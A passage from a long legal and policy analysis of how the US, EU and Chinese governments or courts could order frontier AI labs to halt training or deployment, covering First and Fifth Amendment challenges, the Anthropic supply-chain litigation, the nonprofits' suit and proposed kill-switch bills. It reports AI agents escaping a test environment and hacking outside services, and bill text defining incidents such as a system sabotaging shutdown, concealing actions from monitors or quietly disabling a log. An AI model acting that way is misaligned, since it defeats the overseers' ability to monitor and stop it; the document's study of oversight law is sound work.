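The NSA may soon stop relying on requests. Reuters' sources said it was considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, and a requirement that companies show it significant code-breaking results first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules, or which agency would enforce them. One source said some foreign cryptographers might be barred from seeing their own work, much as Restricted Data can be off limits to the person who discovered it. Security expert Christopher Soghoian expects the effort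 to fail because foreign companies will do the research anyway. A pause that both the United States and China observed would answer that objection, but the US government wanted this one partly to keep the results from China, and China had no way to verify it.

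## How courts and the Constitution limit a halt order

A lab that receives a binding order can sue. It would probably argue first that no statute authorizes the order, which is how the steel companies beat Truman in 1952. Even a halt that Congress had clearly authorized would have to comply with the Constitution, so the lab would also bring claims about free speech, fair procedure and compensation. The free speech claim is strong against an order that stops researchers from publishing but fairly weak against one that stops a data center from training a model.

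### Code, weights and free speech

To challenge a halt order under the First Amendment, a lab must show that the order restricts speech or expressive conduct. If the order forbids speech in advance, it is a prior restraint, and courts presume it unconstitutional. If the order restricts something that isn't expressive, the government needs little more than a rational reason for it.

The closest precedents date from the 1990s, when the government treated encryption software as a munition and required a license to export it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. According to Mark and Scher, he complained that the rules kept him from teaching the algorithm, presenting it at conferences or discussing it online. A district court ruled for him in 1996, and an appeals court agreed in 1999. The appeals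 court then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, so the 1999 ruling is not binding precedent.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court heard the case of an Ohio law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his website. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but added that national security can outweigh that protection. Today's export rules exempt widely published software, an exemption the Harvard Law Review describes as a way of writing First Amendment values into the rules.

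Bernstein and Junger both wanted to publish code that people could read. The appeals court in Bernstein's case declined to decide whether object code, the version a computer runs, is speech, though it said that much software is surely not expressive. Mark and Scher overstate the ruling when they say the court denied that object code is speech. Weights are at least as hard for people to read as object code, so a company that keeps its weights secret would struggle to call them speech. A company that publishes its weights has a better argument, because other researchers study them and write about what they find. But in 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs. That court accepted that the program was speech but treated the order as aimed at what the program did.

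A lab might have a stronger argument under *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws on how social media companies moderate posts. The Supreme Court majority said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts by its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does. A lab could argue that it makes similar choices when it trains a model to hold certain values. Amodei has said that Anthropic's training gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality", and judges quoted that remark in a 2026 ruling against the company.

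But Justice Barrett, who joined the *Moody* majority, wondered in a separate opinion whether a company expresses anything when it leaves content decisions to an AI tool. The platforms were also fighting laws that dictated what they had to carry, while a halt on training doesn't restrict what a lab's models may say.

### Stopping machines instead of publications

A lab would argue that a government can silence people by cutting off what they need to speak. In 1983, the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that large newspapers used, and a lab could compare its chips to that paper and ink. The argument has some force if the order singles out labs because of what their models tell people, but much less if it covers every training run above a certain amount of computing, whatever the subject.

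The government's best precedent is *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), in which the Supreme Court let New York officials seek to close an adult bookstore for a year because of prostitution on the premises. The closure would stop the sale of books, but the officials were acting on conduct unrelated to the books. A government that halts training because a model might break out of a data center and attack other computers could make much the same argument.

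Even judges who thought training partly expressive would probably apply a milder test than the one for prior restraints. The government would have to show that the order serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary. In January 2025, the Supreme Court used a test of this kind when it unanimously upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. A halt on training should be easier to defend than that law, because it affects a model that doesn't exist yet rather than a service on which millions of Americans were already speaking.

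Officials could weaken their case for a halt by giving the wrong reason. If they said they feared future models would spread propaganda or explain how to make a pathogen, a judge might decide that the order was really about content. Their case would be stronger if they cited hacking, theft of the weights or loss of control.

Orders against public release are harder to classify. Customers use chatbots to write and to learn, and they could sue too. Mark and Scher still expect courts to accept a licensing system for releases as an "administrative prior restraint", which is lawful if the procedure protects the applicant. The Supreme Court set out such protections in a 1965 film censorship case, which required the censor to decide quickly, go to court to justify a ban, and get a prompt ruling. Commerce's June order against Anthropic would fail that test, because it set no deadline and left it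 to the company to sue.

An order forbidding staff to publish their research would be the hardest to defend, even though the government won a temporary ban on publication in the *Progressive* case. A lawyer drafting a halt order would therefore restrict chips rather than papers and conference talks. That would also suit a rival government, which has more to fear from training runs than from papers.

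### Fair procedure and compensation

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from depriving anyone of property without due process. To challenge a halt order on this ground, a lab would have to show that it had a protected interest in continuing its work and that officials gave it no fair chance to object. Mark and Scher consider this risk to a licensing law negligible, but advise regulators to specify what entitlement a lab has to develop a model and when it begins. A lab halfway through a licensed training run would have a much better claim than one still waiting for permission.

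The government doesn't always have to hold a hearing before it orders a halt. In 1981, the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors immediately stop surface mining that endangered the public. The mine's owner could ask for temporary relief from the order, and officials had to answer within five days. An AI law could use almost the same wording.

But officials eventually have to give their reasons. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged President Barack Obama's order to give up wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the company was entitled to see and rebut the unclassified evidence. The court did not question the president's national security judgment. A halt order that, like Lutnick's letter, gave no reasons would be vulnerable unless officials supplied them soon afterwards.

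The Fifth Amendment also requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. The government has a close precedent in its favor. In October 1942, the War Production Board ordered most American gold mines to close so that miners and equipment could go to more urgent work. The order stayed in force for nearly three years. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the government owed the owners no compensation because it had not occupied or used the mines.

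The Board had acted under wartime allocation powers worded much like those in today's Defense Production Act, so the case also supports a president who argues that the power to allocate includes the power to stop an industry. That support is limited because the country was fighting a declared war and the Board had a use for the resources the mines gave up.

If the government halts a lab under the Defense Production Act and uses its chips elsewhere, the order looks more like a real allocation, but also more like a taking. Leaving the chips idle would weaken both the government's argument that the order is an allocation and the lab's argument that it is a taking.

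If the chips do sit idle, the lab would have to show that the order went far enough to be a taking. Judges weigh the owner's loss, its reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. In 2002, the Supreme Court refused to treat a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe as an automatic taking. A lab facing a halt of two or three years could fairly respond that AI chips, unlike land, quickly become obsolete. A six-week halt would be very unlikely to qualify as a taking. Even a lab that won would normally get money from the government, not permission to resume training.

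### Review of an agency's reasons

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a court can set aside an agency decision that is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's legal powers. A lab would try to show that officials ignored evidence or an obvious milder measure. For example, if Anthropic had sued in June, it could have pointed to its tests showing that other public models found the same software flaws.

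The government can avoid much of this review by using export controls or a presidential order. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most of Commerce's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, and the Supreme Court has held that the president is not an agency under that Act. A lab would then have to prove that the order violated the Constitution or went beyond the statute. The statutory argument might well succeed, because federal judges stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws in 2024, and the tariff ruling shows that they will read a president's emergency powers narrowly.

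Judges defer to officials much more on facts than on what the law means. They are reluctant to rule that a danger to national security isn't real, particularly when some of the evidence is secret. So a lab would be wise to concede that its models might be dangerous and argue that the law doesn't cover them.

### How quickly a court can suspend an order

Courts can block government orders within a day or two. President Trump signed his first travel ban on a Friday in January 2017. A judge in Brooklyn partly blocked it the next evening, and a judge in Seattle suspended most of it nationwide within a week. In September 2020, the Commerce Department announced a ban on the Chinese app WeChat under IEEPA, to take effect two days later. A magistrate judge in San Francisco blocked it before it took effect, mainly because WeChat's users had raised serious free speech questions.

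To get a court to suspend a halt order while the case proceeds, a lab must show that it will probably win, that it will otherwise suffer harm no court can repair, and that fairness and the public interest favor it. A lab halted alone could convincingly claim harm from losing its lead over competitors. If the government halted every American lab at once, each would keep its place relative to the others and could complain only about foreign competitors. A general halt might therefore survive the first hearing more easily than a targeted one, although it raises a harder question about statutory authority.

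A lab's early court victory may also be short-lived or narrow. The Supreme Court let a later version of the travel ban take effect in December 2017 and upheld it the following June. In 2025, the Court told judges that injunctions should generally protect only the parties who sued. If that rule applied, one lab's injunction would leave its competitors halted until they sued as well.

Firms usually obey a halt order while they wait for a court to rule on it. The steel companies did in 1952, and Anthropic switched off its models within hours in June 2026. A company can legally ignore an executive order and argue in its defense later that the order was invalid, but its executives may face prison if the court disagrees. So if a judge refuses to suspend the order at the start, a six-week halt will usually be over before a court rules on whether it was lawful.

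### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The litigation over Anthropic's supply-chain designation shows how judges treat an actual national-security measure against a lab. After Anthropic refused to relax the contractual restrictions that Hegseth objected to, the Pentagon excluded Claude from its supply chain. It acted under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results.

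In August 2026, a federal district court in Northern California found that one of the two designations was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). That case concerned a 2018 procurement law that lets an agency exclude a supplier to reduce the risk that someone will "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" the agency's information technology. The agency head must first find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

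Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had ample support for its decision. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute about whether the contract barred using Claude in a military operation already under way. The majority rejected the due process claim because the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic its reasons and then heard the company's objections. It rejected the free speech claim because it thought the Pentagon had responded to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to the company's support for AI regulation.

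The ruling only partly supports a government that wants to halt a lab. The majority accepted the Pentagon's account of the danger and allowed it to act before hearing from the company, both of which would help defend a halt. However, the government was acting as a customer choosing what to buy, and Anthropic could still train models and sell them to others. A government that ordered a lab to stop training would have no contract term to point to, so it would need another answer to a claim of retaliation. A good answer would be that the halt applied to every lab.

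CCIA, a technology trade association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and creates more uncertainty for contractors. Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, that he skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with the one in California. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicts that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending when Morse wrote on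 November 20.

The D.C. Circuit heard the case on May 19 and took four months to decide it. The dispute still wasn't over on September 25, seven months after Hegseth's ultimatum to the company. At this pace, a one-year halt could easily expire before litigation over it ended.

### Asking a court to impose the halt

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a California state court in San Francisco. *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (Nagle, 2026) describes the suit as an attempt to get the court to freeze frontier development over the risks of cyberattacks and catastrophe.

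The nonprofits want more than any federal official has ordered. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, reports that they ask the judge to ban the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than the best they had on the day of the suit. They also want to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable AI. The injunction would therefore cover pretraining and some internal use of models.

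Their legal basis is California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties seek injunctions against unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

- letting AI systems recursively improve themselves
- building AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence
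- deploying advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- deploying models that break into other people's computers
- deploying models that may slip out of their developers' control.

The nonprofits also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the health or comfort of the public.

Much of their evidence comes from the companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July and hacked an outside platform, and how OpenAI took days to discover this. It quotes Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

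The suit still faces serious obstacles:

- Standing. Private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property. California's highest court ruled in 2023 that an organization can qualify by diverting staff time to fight a practice, so the nonprofits may clear this hurdle.
- Illegality. Hacking is a crime, but no statute forbids building a more capable model. The nonprofits need the nuisance theory, or the law's vaguer ban on "unfair" practices, to cover development itself.
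- Proof of future harm. Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of control failures persuasive but objects that the nonprofits treat incomplete understanding of a system as inability to control it. Drugs and aircraft are never fully predictable either.
- The wording of the injunction. A company may not know whether a model is more capable than last year's until it has trained and tested it. A limit on computing would be much easier to obey and to check.
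- The judge's role. California judges can decline to use this law to settle complicated questions of economic policy, and the companies will say that these belong to lawmakers. An injunction is also government action, so the companies could raise the same constitutional defenses as they could against a president.

Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported in September that lawyers doubted anyone could sue to stop a disaster before it happened. Such a suit seems unlikely to succeed in full. A court could more plausibly issue a narrower order, perhaps against deploying agents that have already attacked outside systems, because the harm has happened and the law against it is clear.

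State governments are better placed than nonprofits to seek a halt in court, because protecting the public is their job. On September 28, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court in Highlands County to intervene, according to News Service of Florida's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026). Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that his motion would block OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

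Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November. After the filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The motion may have contributed, but a security incident had already given the company enough reason to stop.

These suits matter to a foreign government because a judge could halt the labs without the president's help. The US government would also have to decide whether to support the injunction, oppose it or stay silent, and the Chinese government could see what it chose.

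Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California have also sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow development. If those companies settled the nonprofits' case by jointly promising to stop, they might strengthen the antitrust case against them. Obeying an injunction would be much safer, as would a voluntary agreement that the president approved under section 708 of the Defense Production Act.

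## Laws that would give a government an express power to halt

A lab's best argument in court against an order to halt is that no statute authorizes it. Congress could remove that argument by passing a law specifying who may halt a lab and when, and its members proposed several such bills in 2026. The European Union already has such a law, but it covers the sale of models, not their training.

A halt law has to specify which official can give the order, what that official must find first, which activities the order can stop, how long it lasts and who can review it. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complains that lawmakers who want AI kill switches have left much of this "dangerously unclear".

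A rival government should first look at what the law requires officials to find before they can order a halt. If they may act only after a model has caused harm, they can't use the law to keep an agreement under which both countries stop before any harm occurs.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on July 23. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

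The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) gives the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary can issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Any of these would count:

- A system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
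- A system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- A system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The threshold is high for harm but very low for concealment and unintended goals. A coding agent that quietly switched off a log to finish its task might qualify, even if this harmed nobody.

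Incidents during red-teaming or other structured testing are exempt, which could exclude Lieu's main example, the July incident in which OpenAI's models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) describes the models roaming the internet unchecked for four days and getting into at least four public services. Because they had escaped from a test environment, OpenAI could argue that the exemption applied. A judge would probably say that the exemption ended once the models got out, but the drafters could easily make this explicit.

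The order must be proportionate to the incident. It may require the company to cut off users, stop inference (the running of a trained model) or shut the system down completely. The bill sets no limit on how long an order lasts. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and must obey in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also seek review in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order.

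An order to stop inference would apply to the lab's own researchers as well as its customers, whereas the June export order did not apply to American staff. It would probably not cover a new pretraining run. The bill covers systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing, and companies that earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous year, so Lieu and Moran evidently had commercial products in mind. The Secretary's order "may include" the listed actions, which leaves room for others, but a court that applied the major questions doctrine would be unlikely to read that phrase as granting power over all training.

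The bill would do more to make a halt practical. It would require labs to be able to suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use, which is finer control than Anthropic had in June. Officials could check compliance through inspections and the system's own records. A company that defied an order could owe up to $20 million a day, or $840 million over six weeks, a much stronger deterrent than the $10,000 fine in the Defense Production Act.

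### The broader proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more bills. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar also want to ban some development outright. None of the five bills is law.

| Bill | Status on December 5, 2026 | Who decides | What triggers a halt | Does it reach training? |
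|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced July 23 | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | Probably not; it covers running a model and access to it |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced December 3 | New Commerce regulator | A model lacks approval for release | No reported limit on training |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Revised bill put forward; original introduced July 23 | New Commerce regulator | A model is dangerous | No reported limit on training |
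| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, released December 2 | Commerce Secretary and the department's AI center | Serious and immediate danger, or failure to meet safety standards | Yes, through limits on capability growth or development inputs |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Unveiled September 23 | Congress, with a new department to enforce its decision | The pause needs no finding; the ban depends on a definition | Yes |

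Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to a conventional license. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues see as a formal version of the administration's current vetting. Because a model couldn't be released without approval, officials wouldn't have to prove an emergency to block it. But a lab waiting for approval could presumably keep training its next model.

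Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards and leaves stronger state laws in place. Representative Jay Obernolte led the original bill but is not formally a sponsor of the revision. The original covered audits, incident reports and transparency, and would have set uniform national rules to avoid a patchwork of state ones, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

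A law on training could borrow a definition from an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The draft defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has only "initiated the training" of one. A regulator could therefore tell at the start of a run that a company was covered, without waiting to see what the finished model could do.

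The SAFE AI Act is the draft most relevant to a rival worried about AI speeding up AI research. Its sponsors are Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. Government evaluators would work inside the labs and test models before internal use and before release. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could require companies to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow or on "inputs to the development of frontier models", most obviously computing. If the center capped computing at the size of the last training run, labs could not scale up, and a low enough cap would amount to a halt.

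The center could also require meaningful human oversight of research, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Most of these measures would start 18 months after the bill became law, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not take effect until mid-2028. The Commerce Secretary, however, would get emergency powers almost at once. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs describes these powers as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

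*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has clear rules for reviewing models. Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that the regulator would be a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress itself would order the pause, so no official would need to find that a particular model was dangerous. The bill would also permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence. People who broke either rule could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", presumably dissolution.

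*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, argues that the bill only holds labs to their word, because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all said they would stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards. The bill's definition of superintelligence is a weak point, though, because it includes any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some existing models might already fit this definition, in which case the new department would have to supervise their destruction.

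If China agreed to stop its labs on condition that the United States did the same, most of these bills would be little help. The agreement would not be a covered incident under the AI Kill Switch Act, and it would not make any model an immediate danger. The SAFE AI Act might work better, because the center could write an agreed limit on computing into its rules if the final text let it regulate for that purpose. The Sanders and Casar bill would already have imposed a pause, and would make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

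### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can already request that a provider restrict a general-purpose model's availability on the market, withdraw the model or recall it. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act allows this where it is "necessary and appropriate". Under Article 101, a provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Both articles have applied since August 2, 2026. The provider normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, except in urgent cases, and it can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

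The power does not extend to training, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. The Commission should hear about the largest runs, because a provider must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold for systemic risk, normally 10²⁵ operations. But the Commission could not use Article 93 to stop a run. Whether the power covers internal use is less clear. The Act's preamble says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, but the Commission cannot withdraw a model from the market if the lab has never put it there.

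Article 93 covers sales in Europe but not training runs. An American lab could therefore satisfy the Commission by leaving the European market and training as before. If the US government asked the Commission to halt the French company Mistral, the Commission could cite the same limit.

### Whether anyone should have a standing power

The best argument for a halt law is that the US government already acts as if it had one. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes Rozenshtein's complaint that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent framework for using it. The Center for American Progress warns that under secret rules, officials could give one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and refuse the other, or hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's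 family had invested. The Center accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, but wants disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

Congress could override an order only by passing a law, since the Supreme Court has ruled legislative vetoes unconstitutional. It could get a similar result by making every order expire after, say, 60 days unless a new law extended it.

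A statute could also make favoritism worse. If an unfriendly administration singled out a lab, the lab could no longer argue that the order had no legal basis, and judges are reluctant to second-guess officials about danger. The AI Kill Switch Act defines concealment and loss of control so loosely that a hostile Secretary would seldom wait long for an incident that qualified. Court review helps, but it may come too late. A rule that covers every training run above a computing threshold seems a better protection, because officials would have to halt a favored company too.

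Speed is another argument for a standing power, but officials can act quickly only once they know about an incident. The AI Kill Switch Act would give a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, and OpenAI took days to notice the July escape. The Secretary might be able to stop a model within hours of a report, but that report could come more than two weeks after the incident.

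Some critics think that built-in shutdown mechanisms would be dangerous. An opinion piece in CyberScoop compares them to the Clipper Chip, which the Clinton administration promoted in 1993. The chip encrypted users' messages but gave the government a way to read them. A researcher found a serious flaw in it the next year, and the project failed. The author would prefer mandatory red-teaming, stronger security requirements and clear liability rules.

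The comparison is only partly fair, because the Clipper Chip would have given the government a way into a huge number of private devices, whereas under the AI Kill Switch Act the lab would control the switch and the government would send it an order. Labs can already turn off their own models. Still, hackers who took over a well-engineered shutdown system could cut off every customer at once, so the security rules would matter as much as the mechanism. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) dismisses the rogue-AI scenarios behind the bill as science fiction, but that view is harder to defend since the summer's incidents.

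A shutdown would also hurt people who depend on the model, a concern that TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises for businesses. The AI Kill Switch Act partly addresses this by directing officials to consider milder steps, such as slowing a system down or moving customers to an earlier version. Stopping a training run would do less immediate harm, because nobody relies on the model yet. It would still delay the next model's benefits to the public, including any medical or scientific advances it might bring. That loss is hard to measure, and it grows with the length of the halt.

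The bills also give the power to different departments. Homeland Security knows more about protecting power grids and hospitals, while Commerce has the staff who test models. Commerce also promotes American industry, which might make it slow to stop a leading exporter. Sanders and Casar would avoid that conflict by creating a separate department and an expert advisory board, but the department's head would sit in the president's cabinet, as the other two secretaries do. Choosing one department over another would therefore do little to prevent a president from using the power against his enemies.

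### What the bills imply about present law

Lieu said the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). An American negotiator could quote this to Beijing as proof that no such authority exists. But it would be weak evidence, because a bill may clarify a power the government already has, or add procedures and penalties to it. In 1990, the Supreme Court called failed proposals "a particularly dangerous ground" for interpreting an earlier statute. A vote to reject one of these bills would be stronger evidence, as a similar rejection was in the steel seizure case.

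A new law could also reduce the government's power. In October, Anthropic confirmed that it had been circulating a draft bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) says this would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. If the draft had been law in June, Lutnick would have had to prove much more.

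The bills show that lawmakers of both parties think Congress can create a halt power and have worked out how to write one, but the bills have not had a floor vote. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. In the Senate, John Kennedy was preparing a kill switch bill, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported no timetable for a vote on it or on two rival bills. One of the rival bills came from Josh Hawley, who was pressing for a vote with Richard Blumenthal, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that would let Washington block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block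 unsafe models*.

Any bill that doesn't pass by early January will have to be reintroduced in the new Congress, which Democrats will control. Public opinion may help, since half of American adults said in a September poll cited by Frazier that AI development should be paused. The president could still veto a halt law, but he would then find it hard to keep telling Beijing that Congress hadn't given him the authority.

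## How the Chinese party-state directs AI firms

Several statutes let Chinese officials suspend a company's business, and officials can often get a firm to stop without citing any of them. If Washington asked Beijing to halt a Chinese lab, Beijing could not credibly claim that it lacked the authority. In the past six years, the party-state has cancelled a record stock market listing, kept a ride-hailing app out of the app stores for a year and a half, and reversed an American takeover of an AI start-up. These measures affected how companies raised money, whom they served and who owned them, but no Chinese order to stop a training run has become public.

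### What the written law allows

The main AI regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), is both a government agency and the office of a Communist Party commission chaired by Xi Jinping. A company that argues with the CAC is therefore also arguing with the Party.

Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). In practice the filing works much like a license, because the company can't safely launch a public chatbot until officials have accepted it. Article 21 lets regulators suspend a service if the provider commits a serious violation or refuses to correct a lesser one. But Article 2 exempts companies that develop AI without offering it to the public in China. A lab could therefore train a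 model and use it for its own research without filing anything under these measures.

Other laws reach further.

| Law | Article | What officials can do | Does it reach training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures (2023) | 21 | Suspend a service | No |
| Cybersecurity Law (2016 text) | 58 | Restrict network communications in an area during a major security incident, with the State Council's approval | Only by cutting off a data center |
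| Data Security Law (2021) | 45 | Suspend or close a business that breaks data rules | Yes, if officials find a breach |
| National Security Law (2015) | 59 | Review key technologies and other major activities | Probably, though the article sets out no stop order |
| Foreign Trade Law (revised 2025) | 20 | Ban or restrict exports of listed technologies | No |
| Foreign investment review measures (2021) | 12 | Forbid an investment or have it reversed | Only by cutting off money |

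The Data Security Law is probably the best legal basis for stopping a training run, because it covers the collection, storage and use of data, all of which training requires. Officials would first have to find that the lab had failed to protect its data properly or had mishandled "core data", the law's term for the data most closely tied to national security. Frontier labs train on enormous amounts of text from many sources, so an inspector who wanted to find a breach probably could.

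Under the National Security Law, the government can review a company's activities without first finding a violation. Article 59 covers "key technologies" and any other major activity that may affect national security, which could easily include a frontier training run. It sets no consequence for failing the review. An American court might strike down a halt order over that omission under the major questions doctrine, but Chinese courts have no equivalent doctrine, and officials could fill the gap with a regulation.

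China also has research ethics rules that apply before a product exists. Since December 2023, organizations that develop algorithmic models capable of mobilizing public opinion have had to submit the work to an ethics committee and, in many cases, to outside experts. The committee can suspend or end a project, but it is normally the organization's own, so the rules are a weak tool for stopping a lab whose managers want to continue.

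### Interviews, unwritten guidance and state shareholdings

Chinese regulators often begin with a *yuetan*, or regulatory interview, in which they summon a company's executives and tell them what to change. The Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law provide for such interviews when officials see a security risk. The interview isn't a penalty, but executives seldom ignore the instructions, because the same officials can follow up with an investigation, a fine or a suspension.

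Officials also give unpublished instructions, a practice known as window guidance. In September 2025, the *Financial Times* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop testing and ordering an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. If the report is right, informal instructions were enough to restrict which chips some of the country's largest AI developers could buy. Similar instructions could presumably postpone a training run.

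The Party has organizations inside companies. Its constitution calls for one wherever at least three Party members work, and the Company Law requires firms to provide the necessary conditions for it. In a private company, the Party committee doesn't formally make business decisions, but higher Party bodies can use it to pass instructions to managers and learn what the company is doing. In a halt, this might matter more than a vote on business decisions would.

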